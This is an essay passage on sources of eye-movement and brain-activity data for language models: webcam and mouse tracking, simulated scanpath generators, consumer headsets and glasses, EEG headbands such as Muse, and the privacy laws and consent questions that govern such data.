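Recording people as they read at home on their own computers avoids the largest cost of a laboratory session, the experimenter. Once trained, software can generate eye movements without recording new readers. If either source is good enough for developers, laboratory recordings won't become scarce, however much they cost.

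### Webcams

For *WebQAmGaze* (2023), Ribeiro, Brandl and colleagues recorded 600 people, nearly all outside a laboratory, reading short texts in English, German, Spanish or Turkish. Software in the web page estimated each person's gaze position from the webcam image about 25 times a second, compared with 1,000 for a good laboratory tracker. The average error was around 100 pixels. On the screen, "in" was 48 pixels wide and "competitive" was 150, so an error of that size can put the gaze on the wrong word or line.

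The researchers kept data from only 353 people. Most of the others had answered fewer than half of the questions correctly, and some had equipment that produced fewer than ten estimates a second.

Averaging over many readers recovers some of the accuracy lost with webcams. Nine of the texts came from MECO, so laboratory eye-tracking recordings already existed for them. Ribeiro and colleagues compared the share of reading time that each word received in the webcam and laboratory recordings. The correlation was 0.35 for a text with only four webcam readers, 0.76 for one with 117, and about 0.6 for the English texts. The webcams also overestimated reading times. In one English text, the average time per word was 365 ms, compared with 244 ms in the laboratory.

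Part of the agreement may come from word width. If the gaze estimates were scattered over the page at random, "competitive" would still collect about three times as many as "in". People also spend longer on long words, so even random estimates would partly match real reading times. A fairer test would compare words of the same length.

The saving is also modest. Paid workers received $7, plus a bonus of up to $2, for a session that lasted about 18 minutes and covered roughly 1,080 words of English. After allowing for unusable recordings, pay alone comes to $8 to $10 per 1,000 words, compared with the laboratory estimate of $12, which includes staff and equipment. But workers spent only five or six minutes of the session reading, so longer texts would lower the cost per word.

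*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) describes webcams as typically unsuitable for capturing eye movements during reading, and instead tracks people's mouse movements while they give preference judgements.

### Reading with a mouse or a key

In mouse tracking for reading (MoTR), software blurs all the text except a small area around the pointer, so people must move the mouse along the lines to read. This gives a reading time for each word, whereas ordinary mouse data mostly show scrolling and pauses. MoTR works in a web browser, and readers can skip words or go back.

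In *Mouse Tracking for Reading (MoTR)*, Wilcox, Ding and colleagues tested the method on texts that already had eye-tracking data. The reading times for each word matched the eye-tracking data better than times from self-paced reading did, and they increased linearly with surprisal. *Blind Mice*, a master's thesis by Carlin-Coleman (2025), used the method to reproduce a subtler result from an eye-tracking study, that people slow down when similar words earlier in a sentence interfere with remembering the right one.

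Mouse tracking therefore still provides word-level measures, but its times differ from eye-tracking times. In Popescu and Nisioi's *Exploring Mouse Tracking for Reading on Romanian Data* (2025), five people's average times ranged from 436 to 604 ms per word, roughly twice as long as those of the English readers in MECO. Wilcox and colleagues also noticed that people sometimes sweep the pointer across the text at a fairly constant speed, which gives long words more time simply because they are wider.

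Mouse tracking costs much less than laboratory recording. For *Modeling Bottom-up Information Quality during Language Processing*, Ding, Jäger and colleagues (2025) paid online readers £3.75 each for a session that typically took 25 minutes. The English version had about 1,800 words, so they paid each reader around £2.10 (a little under $3) per 1,000 words. Ordinary text might cost less, because about two thirds of the screens showed only the top or bottom half of each word, which slowed readers down.

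Self-paced reading is probably cheaper still, though it usually doesn't record skips or backward jumps. At the same rate of pay, and assuming people read 150 words a minute, it would cost about £1 per 1,000 words.

These methods describe an average reader better than a particular one. *Replicate me if you can* tested the same people in two eye-tracking sessions and two self-paced reading sessions. It measured how strongly each person responded to features such as word length and surprisal, and whether the people with the strongest responses in one session also had the strongest responses in another. Agreement between sessions that used the same method was high for word length but low for surprisal. Agreement between eye tracking and self-paced reading was low to moderate for most features.

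A developer who wants to know which words are hard for most people could therefore use a cheap method. Adapting a model to a particular reader would be harder, and even a laboratory eye tracker may need several sessions to measure that person's response to surprisal. Ding, Gao and Jäger, in *A Multilingual Cross-Method Dataset for Evaluating the Measurement Reliability of Individual Differences*, plan to run similar tests on mouse tracking in English, German and Chinese.

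### How a simulated reader works

A scanpath generator takes a text and produces a plausible sequence of fixations. The original version of one such generator, which Deng, Reich and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Eyettention*, predicted only which words a reader would look at. Its successor, which Deng, Ding and colleagues (2026) describe in *Eyettention II*, also predicts where in each word the eye lands and how long it stays there. It works much as a language model writes text, producing one fixation at a time:

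1. A language model such as BERT turns each word of the sentence into a vector.
2. A second network summarises the fixations so far, including the words they landed on and how long they lasted.
3. The generator combines this summary with the vectors of nearby words. It gives the closest words the most weight, because people can only make out a few words around the point they are looking at.
4. It assigns a probability to every possible jump, forwards or backwards, and to stopping, then picks one at random according to those probabilities.
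5. It predicts the landing position and duration, adds the new fixation to the sequence and returns to step 2.

When the simulated reader has just reached "caught" in the sentence about Anna, the generator might give a 60% probability to moving on to "fire", 15% to looking at "caught" again and 10% to jumping back three words to "painted", with the rest spread over other options. (These numbers are invented.) During training, the optimiser adjusts the generator to raise the probability of the jump a real reader made and to reduce its errors on landing position and duration.

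It was trained on a modest amount of recorded reading. The English version used roughly eight hours of reading by the 69 native speakers in CELER, and the Chinese version used recordings of 60 people reading 150 sentences.

### How human is it?

Deng and colleagues compared simulated scanpaths with those of real people. Neither the people nor the sentences they read were in the generator's training data. The scores below measure similarity, and 1 means identical. E-Z Reader is an older simulation that psychologists built from explicit rules about attention and word recognition.

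| Scanpaths compared | Fixation position | Fixation duration |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.855 | 0.686 |
| A person and E-Z Reader | 0.840 | 0.612 |
| A person and Eyettention II | 0.879 | 0.762 |

The generator resembles people more closely than they resemble each other, but this doesn't make it more human than they are. An average reader scores well because it lacks individual quirks. If one person looks at a word for 200 ms and another for 300 ms, they differ by 100 ms, while a simulated reader that spends 250 ms differs from each by only 50 ms.

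Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated scanpaths vary less than real ones. One reason is that they penalised squared errors in duration, which rewards predicting the average. Another is temperature, a setting that controls how often the generator picks a less likely jump. For English they used a very low value, 0.04, which makes a jump with a 50% probability more than 250 times as likely to be picked as one with a 40% probability. A higher temperature would add variety, but if it is too high the scanpaths stop making sense.

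The generator is also poor at predicting how long a single fixation lasts. Always guessing the average duration gives a typical error of 67 ms on new English sentences, and Eyettention II only reduces this to 63 ms. A version that is also given the identity of a known reader reduces it to about 61 ms. Much of the remaining error is probably noise, but if a recording contains signs of a reader's confusion or interest, they are likely to be in the variation the generator fails to predict.

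The generator makes larger errors on recordings from a new laboratory. When trained on CELER and tested on ZuCo, which used different texts and equipment, it had a typical duration error of 75 ms, compared with 36 ms for a generator trained on ZuCo. Fine-tuning the CELER version on ZuCo eliminated this difference, and a few hundred readings of single sentences were enough for a large improvement. At 20 words per sentence, 300 readings take about 25 minutes.

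### Does simulated gaze help with language tasks?

Simulated gaze has worked about as well as recorded gaze, which is the best argument for using it. For *Synthesizing Human Gaze Feedback for Improved NLP Performance* (2023), Khurana, Singla and colleagues trained an earlier generator on all 365 readers in CELER, including non-native speakers. They then gave its scanpaths to small networks that detected positive sentiment and sarcasm in short texts. Seven people had read the same texts in front of an eye tracker, so the researchers could compare simulated scanpaths with recorded ones. The table gives F1 scores out of 100.

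| Scanpaths used in training and testing | Sentiment | Sarcasm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4 | 94.4 |
| Random noise | 79.9 | 94.0 |
| Recorded | 83.3 | 95.0 |
| Simulated | 83.3 | 95.1 |
| Simulated, with the generator adjusted to the task | 84.8 | 95.3 |

The row for random noise makes it unlikely that the extra parameters alone explain the gain. But unlike noise, scanpaths also carry simple information about the text, such as which words are long. For the last row, the researchers let the network's task errors adjust the generator, which moved its fixations towards words that mattered for the task. They added no new readers, so the additional gain must have come from the task's labels.

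On four GLUE tasks, simulated scanpaths raised accuracy by only 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points. In the later experiments with BERT, average gains were larger, but only when there were few labelled examples. These results suggest that developers who want gaze data for tasks like these have little reason to record people reading every new text, though the results don't show that simulated gaze is very useful.

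### What a simulation cannot know

A generator can't know more about readers than its makers put into it. Let R stand for everything that went into building it, including the recordings, the designers' assumptions and the text that BERT learned from. T is a new text, B is how people would actually react to it, and S is the simulated gaze. The generator computes S from T, R and random numbers, so:

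I(S; B | T, R) = 0

The left side is the information that S adds about B once T and R are known, and it equals zero. If none of the 69 readers read a chatbot's medical advice, the generator can only apply what it learned from newspaper sentences, such as that people slow down at rare words. It has no data from which to learn that patients reread a particular warning because it frightens them.

IFP makes the same objection to synthetic text, and it has the same weakness. A model in training doesn't already have R, so simulated gaze can still teach it something. The model can also learn from the assumptions that designers build into a simulator. E-Z Reader's behaviour comes mainly from psychologists' theories, yet researchers had used its scanpaths to improve models that paraphrase or shorten sentences even before Eyettention.

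Simulation can also apply what R contains to any amount of text. Running a language model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and training it takes about six, so running a 110-million-parameter BERT over all 15 trillion tokens of Llama 3's training data would take about 1/1,900 of the computation needed to train the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. The generator's own networks are far smaller than BERT, though they would be slow to run because each fixation depends on the previous one. Paying people to read the same text would cost at least $20 billion.

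Simulated gaze is therefore cheap enough to try in pretraining, but it may add little there. A large language model could probably learn to predict average eye movements directly from the same eight hours of recordings, without trillions of simulated fixations. Simulated gaze also cannot provide a reward model with data on how a particular person reacted to an answer.

### Fewer hours, more kinds of reader

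If a few hours of good recordings are enough to train a generator that works on any amount of similar text, there is little reason to record thousands more hours of students reading the news. New recordings are more useful where existing generators fail, such as with unfamiliar kinds of text, other languages, or readers who differ from those in the training data. Such readers probably include children, people with dyslexia, and specialists reading in their own field.

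This variety wouldn't require a large industry. At the earlier estimate of $210 per hour of article reading, eight hours would cost about $1,700. Eight hours for each of 100 combinations of reader, language and type of text would cost about $170,000, plus the expense of finding readers and preparing texts. Some groups would be harder to recruit than students, but even ten times that amount would be tiny compared with what developers already spend on data vendors.

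Better scanpath generators could increase demand for recordings again. Deng and colleagues expect that a larger version of their generator would need much more eye-tracking data, and a bigger language model can't replace those recordings. When they replaced the small BERT with larger models, the predictions generally got worse. But imitating readers more accurately is only useful if it improves something else. In Khurana and colleagues' sentiment test, recorded scanpaths did no better than simulated ones, so even a perfect imitation of those seven readers would probably not have improved the results.

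## Could consumer devices supply the data, and may companies use it?

If a billion people each read for half an hour a day at 238 words a minute, they read about 7.1 trillion words, or 9.5 trillion tokens, a day. That is nearly two thirds of what Meta used to pretrain Llama 3. The billion readers and the half hour are round guesses, and many of those people read the same news stories and posts, so the amount of distinct text is far smaller. People still do plenty of reading, but recordings of their eye movements and brain activity while they read are missing.

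Laboratories and companies such as Conduit pay people to use their equipment. A device that people already own could record them during their ordinary reading, and it wouldn't have to be popular. Ten thousand people read 71 million words in half an hour, which is more than laboratories have ever recorded, by the rough estimate above.

The device needs to show which words the reader was looking at or thinking about, so someone has to know what the text was. The device's maker also has to make the data available.

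### Headsets

Some virtual-reality headsets contain infrared eye trackers that work much like laboratory ones. The trackers let wearers select things by looking at them and let software draw the picture more sharply where the wearer is looking.

The market for headsets and display glasses is small. The research firm Omdia expects companies to ship 6.2 million of them in 2026, 12% fewer than in 2025, according to Apple World Today's *Rebound in declining sales of standalone XR headsets* (2026). Apple shipped 390,000 Vision Pro headsets in 2024, but MacRumors' *Apple Vision Pro Is Still Failing to Catch On* (2026) reports that the market researcher IDC expected it to ship only 45,000 in the last quarter of 2025. Many other headsets, including Meta's Quest 3, can't track eyes, and Meta has stopped selling the Quest Pro, which can.

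*Eye Tracking Signal Quality Evaluation* (Chernysh, Shahriar and colleagues, 2026) tested three headsets by having 30 people look at a series of targets. *Measuring eye-tracking accuracy and its impact on usability in apple vision pro* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) measured the Vision Pro's accuracy in two tests. The table converts the errors from both papers into distances on a page 50 cm away, assuming printed letters are about 2 mm wide.

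| Headset | Typical error | Distance on the page | Letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Vision Pro | 0.9–1.1° | 8–10 mm | 4–5 |
| Meta Quest Pro | 1.0° | 9 mm | 4–5 |
| HTC Vive Pro Eye | 1.5° | 13 mm | 6–7 |
| HTC Vive Focus Vision | 2.4° | 21 mm | 10–11 |

OneStop's laboratory tracker had an average error of about seven tenths of a letter. Lines of ordinary print are about 5 mm apart, so an error of 9 mm can place the recorded gaze on the wrong word or nearly two lines away. A reading app could reduce the problem by showing larger text. But participants in Chernysh and colleagues' study used a chin rest, which people reading at home normally wouldn't.

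The headsets also make mistakes that an average error doesn't show. When people closed their eyes on instruction, the Quest Pro kept marking its samples as valid while the recorded gaze moved by almost 10 degrees. An experimenter might notice this, but in data from people's homes it would look like reading. The participants also read a passage from MECO in each headset, but Chernysh and colleagues used those recordings only to study lost samples, not to test whether the headsets can measure how long people spend on each word.

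Trackers with smaller errors can also be too inaccurate for ordinary text. *Unknown Word Detection for English as a Second Language (ESL) Learners* (2025) reports that most eye trackers are accurate to within 0.2 to 1.1 degrees, which it considers insufficient for real-world reading once people move their heads. Some participants noticed errors of one to three lines even after calibration.

Averaging over thousands of readers would remove much of the random error in recordings from consumer devices, but simulated gaze already describes an average reader easily. The recordings would be more valuable if they showed how a particular person reacted to a particular passage, but precision matters most for that use.

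### Who gets the gaze data?

Apple keeps gaze data on the Vision Pro headset. It states in *Eyes, Hands & Privacy* (2025) that it doesn't receive eye input or share it with apps or websites. An app receives the wearer's selection but not what they looked at beforehand, so even an owner who wanted to give their reading data to a developer couldn't do so through an ordinary app.

Meta is more permissive. According to Meta's *Eye Tracking Privacy Notice* (2025), the Quest Pro deletes its images of the user's eyes after working out where the user is looking. Some features may send the resulting gaze data to Meta's servers, and other companies' apps can receive it in real time if the user agrees. Meta has rules about what those companies may do with the data but warns users that it doesn't control how they use, store or share it. Tech Policy Press notes that Apple's approach is not the industry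 standard, and that companies are interested in eye tracking for advertising and for monitoring attention.

A company that wanted gaze data from reading could therefore make a reading app for a headset that shares such data with apps, and ask users for permission to use it. The company would know the exact text being read and would not need to supervise laboratory sessions. The main difficulty would be finding people who want to read in a headset.

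### Glasses that recognise reading

People are more likely to read in glasses, which are also selling faster. Telecompaper's *Over 4 mln AI glasses ship in H1, Meta takes 80% of market* cites an Omdia count of 4.2 million AI glasses shipped in the first half of 2026, more than double the number a year earlier. Meta became the market leader with its Ray-Ban glasses, which launched with an outward-facing camera but none that films the eyes. Later models may be different, since DIGITIMES's trade report *AI glasses partners drive growth* (August 2026) describes eye and head tracking as becoming a main focus.

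Meta already has research glasses, Project Aria, that film both the wearer's eyes and the surroundings. In *Reading Recognition in the Wild*, Yang, Alam and colleagues (2025) used them to collect about 100 hours of recordings from 111 people. The wearers read for some of that time and did other things for the rest, sometimes with text in view. Most of the researchers work at Meta, and they want AI assistants to be able to keep a record of what the wearer has read.

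Researchers trained a small model to decide whether someone is reading from two seconds of eye and head movements and a tiny patch of video around where the person is looking. It was right 86.9% of the time, compared with 82.3% when using eye movements alone. The model has only 137,000 parameters, so it can run on a newer version of the glasses, which the researchers estimate would last at least four hours on a charge.

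This accuracy is less impressive over a whole day. When people were doing everyday things other than reading, the model recognised this 95.2% of the time. Someone who reads for half an hour of a 16-hour day spends 930 minutes not reading, and the model would mistake 4.8% of that, about 45 minutes, for reading. Even if it also detected all 30 minutes of real reading, most of the time it labelled as reading would be spent on something else. Discarding periods when no text was in view would remove many of these mistakes.

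The model detects when someone is reading but not what they are reading. To identify the text, Yang and colleagues propose running text-recognition software on the part of the image around the reader's gaze. The Aria glasses' camera may not be sharp enough for this. *Reading in the Dark with Foveated Event Vision* (2025) calculates that a lower-case letter in 12-point type, seen from 50 cm, is only about 6.7 pixels tall in the camera's image, which is barely enough for the software.

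A better camera would solve that problem but make the privacy problem worse. Yang and colleagues point out that their model protects privacy because it runs on the glasses. But they also suggest sending images off the glasses once the wearer starts reading, so that larger models can process them. Those images would include private messages and medical letters as well as newspapers. A developer short of text might find this private writing more valuable than the eye movements. Even if the wearer had agreed to share it, the people who wrote it would not have.

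### Phones

Billions of people read on phones, which have a camera facing the reader and software that already has access to the text on the screen. But the camera would probably track gaze even less precisely than the webcams in the WebQAmGaze experiment, because people move their phones around much more than their computer screens. It would also have to stay on while people read, which would drain the battery and probably alarm them.

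Scrolling is easier to record than gaze. A phone shows only a few sentences of a long answer at a time, so an app can estimate how long someone spent on each part without the camera. These estimates may be more useful than imprecise gaze data for judging chatbot answers, as mouse movements were in Chang and colleagues' experiment.

### Fifty thousand hours from Muse headbands

Brain recordings already exist in much larger quantities than recordings of reading. Companies that sell EEG headbands have accumulated tens of millions of hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Wearable sleep trackers are using your brainwaves to train AI models*, which cites an investigation by Science magazine and the Pulitzer Center. Someone who sleeps in a headband for eight hours every night produces 2,920 hours of recordings a year, so about 3,400 people could supply ten million hours in a year.

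The investigation, published in November 2026, found that the Canadian company Interaxon had trained an AI model on about 50,000 hours of recordings from users of its Muse headband. Bradbury (2026), in *Muse sleep band users weren't told their brain data was training AI*, writes that the company hadn't explicitly told those users about the training. When *Science* asked, Interaxon's marketing chief, Nadia Kumentas, agreed that users should be explicitly informed. The company then changed its privacy policy to mention training on de-identified data. By then the model had learned from the recordings, and it is very hard to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model.

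Interaxon had removed names and email addresses first, but it is uncertain how much this protects people. Tech Times UK's *Muse Users' Brain Data Was Used To Train AI* (2026) cites a 2018 study in which software identified people with 88.4% accuracy from EEG recorded at rest. That study had only 17 participants, and picking out one person among hundreds of thousands of customers is much harder. Muse headbands also have fewer electrodes than clinical systems. The risk would be greater if someone had another recording of the same person for comparison.

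Interaxon's inadequate policy was not unusual. Science reviewed 57 companies that collect brain data and found only six that explicitly ruled out selling it. Four had no privacy policy, and 11 had one that applied only to visitors to their website.

A more basic limitation for language models is that these recordings come from people who were asleep, not reading, so they have no accompanying text and can't teach a model how people understand a sentence. Interaxon trained a brain foundation model. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (Hanley, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers typically hide part of an unlabelled recording and train the model to fill the gap from what comes before and after. This is similar to pretraining on text, except that the model learns the regularities of brain signals.

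Such a model might still help indirectly. Because it has already learned what EEG usually looks like, it might help researchers separate signal from noise in a smaller set of recordings made during reading, though someone would still have to collect those recordings. Hanley and colleagues include AI training among the possible uses of brain foundation models.

Earbuds could eventually supply brain data. CFG, a think tank, points out that Apple has patented earbuds with EEG sensors. If people wore them while reading on a phone, the phone could record the text while the earbuds recorded brain activity. However, earbuds have room for only a few electrodes, and even a full EEG cap gives a noisy signal. Few companies seem to be pursuing brain data for language models so far. In July 2026, Encord, which makes software for preparing training data, ran a trial with the neurotechnology company Zander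 Labs. The trial is a sign of commercial interest, but it was in robotics.

### Laws that cover brains but not eyes

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any information about an identifiable person, including their eye movements and brain activity. A company needs a legal basis to use it, such as the person's consent or a legitimate interest that the person's own interests don't override. The rules are stricter for health data and for biometric data used to identify someone, and a company will usually need explicit consent to use either.

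A recording of someone reading the news doesn't obviously fall into either category. But eye movements can provide evidence of dyslexia, and EEG can show signs of epilepsy. The EU's highest court has also ruled that data can count as sensitive even if it reveals sensitive facts only indirectly. A cautious developer would therefore ask for explicit consent before using either kind of recording.

Several American states have instead passed laws specifically about neural data. Colorado passed the first comprehensive one in 2024, according to Huxiu's *科技巨头想收割你的大脑* (2026), and California followed later that year. Montana and Connecticut passed theirs in 2025. These laws define neural data as information from measuring nervous system activity, which includes recordings from an EEG headband but not from a camera pointed at the eye.

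UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology, which its member states adopted in November 2025, is broader. It also addresses other data from which someone could infer a person's mental state. That would include eye movements if a company used them to detect confusion or interest. The recommendation isn't legally binding.

| Rule | Brain recordings | Eye movements |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Personal data, with stricter rules if they reveal health or identify people | The same |
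| Colorado | Consent required, if the company uses them for identification | Not neural data |
| California | Sensitive data, and people can limit some uses | Not neural data, even if a company infers thoughts from them |
| Montana | Consent required | Excluded as a physical effect of neural activity |
| Connecticut | Consent required, for the central nervous system only | Not neural data |
| UNESCO recommendation | Included, but not binding | Included when used to infer mental states |

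Colorado's condition about identification could leave an important gap. A developer doesn't need to identify anyone to train a language model on brain recordings, so it could argue that the neural data rules don't apply.

Eye movements still have some protection in these states. They can count as ordinary personal data under general privacy laws, and some states also restrict scans of the face or iris, which could affect the camera images that an eye tracker uses. But treating eye and brain recordings differently makes little sense for the uses discussed here. Suppose a company records a person reading two chatbot answers with both an EEG cap and an eye tracker, and uses both recordings to guess which answer they prefer. The company has the same purpose for each recording and learns the same thing about the person, but California counts only the EEG recording as neural data. Laws like this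 could push developers towards gaze data, which is also cheaper to collect.

The United States has no clear federal rule on whether companies may use this data. Leong (2026), in *Your Sleep Tracker May Have A Hidden Side Gig*, calls the federal situation a chaotic mess. ZME Science reports that three senators have asked the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, to investigate how neurotechnology companies handle brain data.

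Chile has gone furthest in applying the law to a consumer device. It was the first country to protect brain data in its constitution, and in August 2023 its Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, which sells EEG headsets, to delete the recordings of Senator Guido Girardi, who had brought a case against the company. Open Forum's *Your brain for sale* calls this the world's first ruling on commercial neural data. Deletion works for a stored file but would do much less if a company had already trained a model on it.

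### The case for strict consent

People choose what to write, but they have little control over how their eyes or brain react to what they read. A reader might not tell a company that an article about cancer frightened them, but might reveal it by rereading a sentence several times. Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People’s Privacy?* reports that ethicists worry about this kind of access to people's inner reactions. Hanley and colleagues argue that neural data has a stronger claim to protection than text or images, because it comes from people's bodies and researchers have traditionally collected it under strict rules.

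The Muse case gives companies a practical reason to ask first, because users who object after a model has been trained can't easily take their data back. Users may also have little say over who holds the recordings later, since more than two thirds of the companies in Science's review allow brain data to pass to a buyer of the business. Consent would need to cover training specifically, because people who buy a headband to sleep better don't expect their data to train an AI model.

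The data could be plentiful even under strict consent rules. If 1% of the 6.2 million headsets and display glasses expected to ship in 2026 had suitable eye trackers and owners who agreed to share half an hour of reading a day, their recordings would cover about 440 million words daily, at least seven times as many as laboratories have published. Like the students in most laboratory studies, the volunteers would not be typical readers.

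### Would it leave the data with a few companies?

The main argument against strict consent rules is that they favour companies that already have customers. A device maker can ask millions of people for permission on a single screen during set-up. An outside developer has to persuade people to install an app, ask them separately for permission, and hope that the device maker allows access to the data. This would be even harder for a university.

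Meta already makes most AI glasses. In the first half of 2026, 96% of the AI glasses shipped had no display, and Meta made 94% of those, according to Counterpoint Research figures reported in Horne (2026), *The smart glasses market has more than doubled in the last year*. If such glasses gained eye trackers, Meta could collect far more recordings of people reading than anyone else. Its share of headsets and display glasses is smaller and fell from 61.2% in the second quarter of 2025 to 45.7% a year later, according to IDC's *Display Glasses Carry the Market as Headset Demand Cools*.

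In the Ethics Advice Mechanism's September 2026 statement, *Governing neuro-AI*, the European Group on Ethics argues that rules about individuals' data are not enough. It wants governments to look at the whole infrastructure that makes it possible to collect and reuse brain data, including devices, cloud services, models and business practices. The statement focuses on neurotechnology, so it would not obviously apply to glasses that only track the eyes. It is advice to the European Commission and has no legal force.

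Hanley and colleagues suggest treating brain data less as property and more as something to govern collectively, which could mean letting an independent body decide who may train on it. This is a better response to the concentration of data in a few companies than weakening consent rules. Device makers have an advantage whether the rules are strict or lax, because the recordings start out on their hardware. With lax rules, a large AI company could also acquire years of recordings by buying a struggling headband maker.

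People could also take their recordings elsewhere. The GDPR gives them a right to receive a reusable copy of data they have provided to a company, if the company processes the data automatically and relies on their consent or a contract. EU regulators interpret this right to cover data from wearable devices. Someone who had let a device maker store their gaze data could therefore give a copy to a university or a rival developer. The right wouldn't help if the device deleted the data within seconds, as privacy-conscious designs do. In that case, a developer could still pay volunteers to use its own equipment, as Conduit did.
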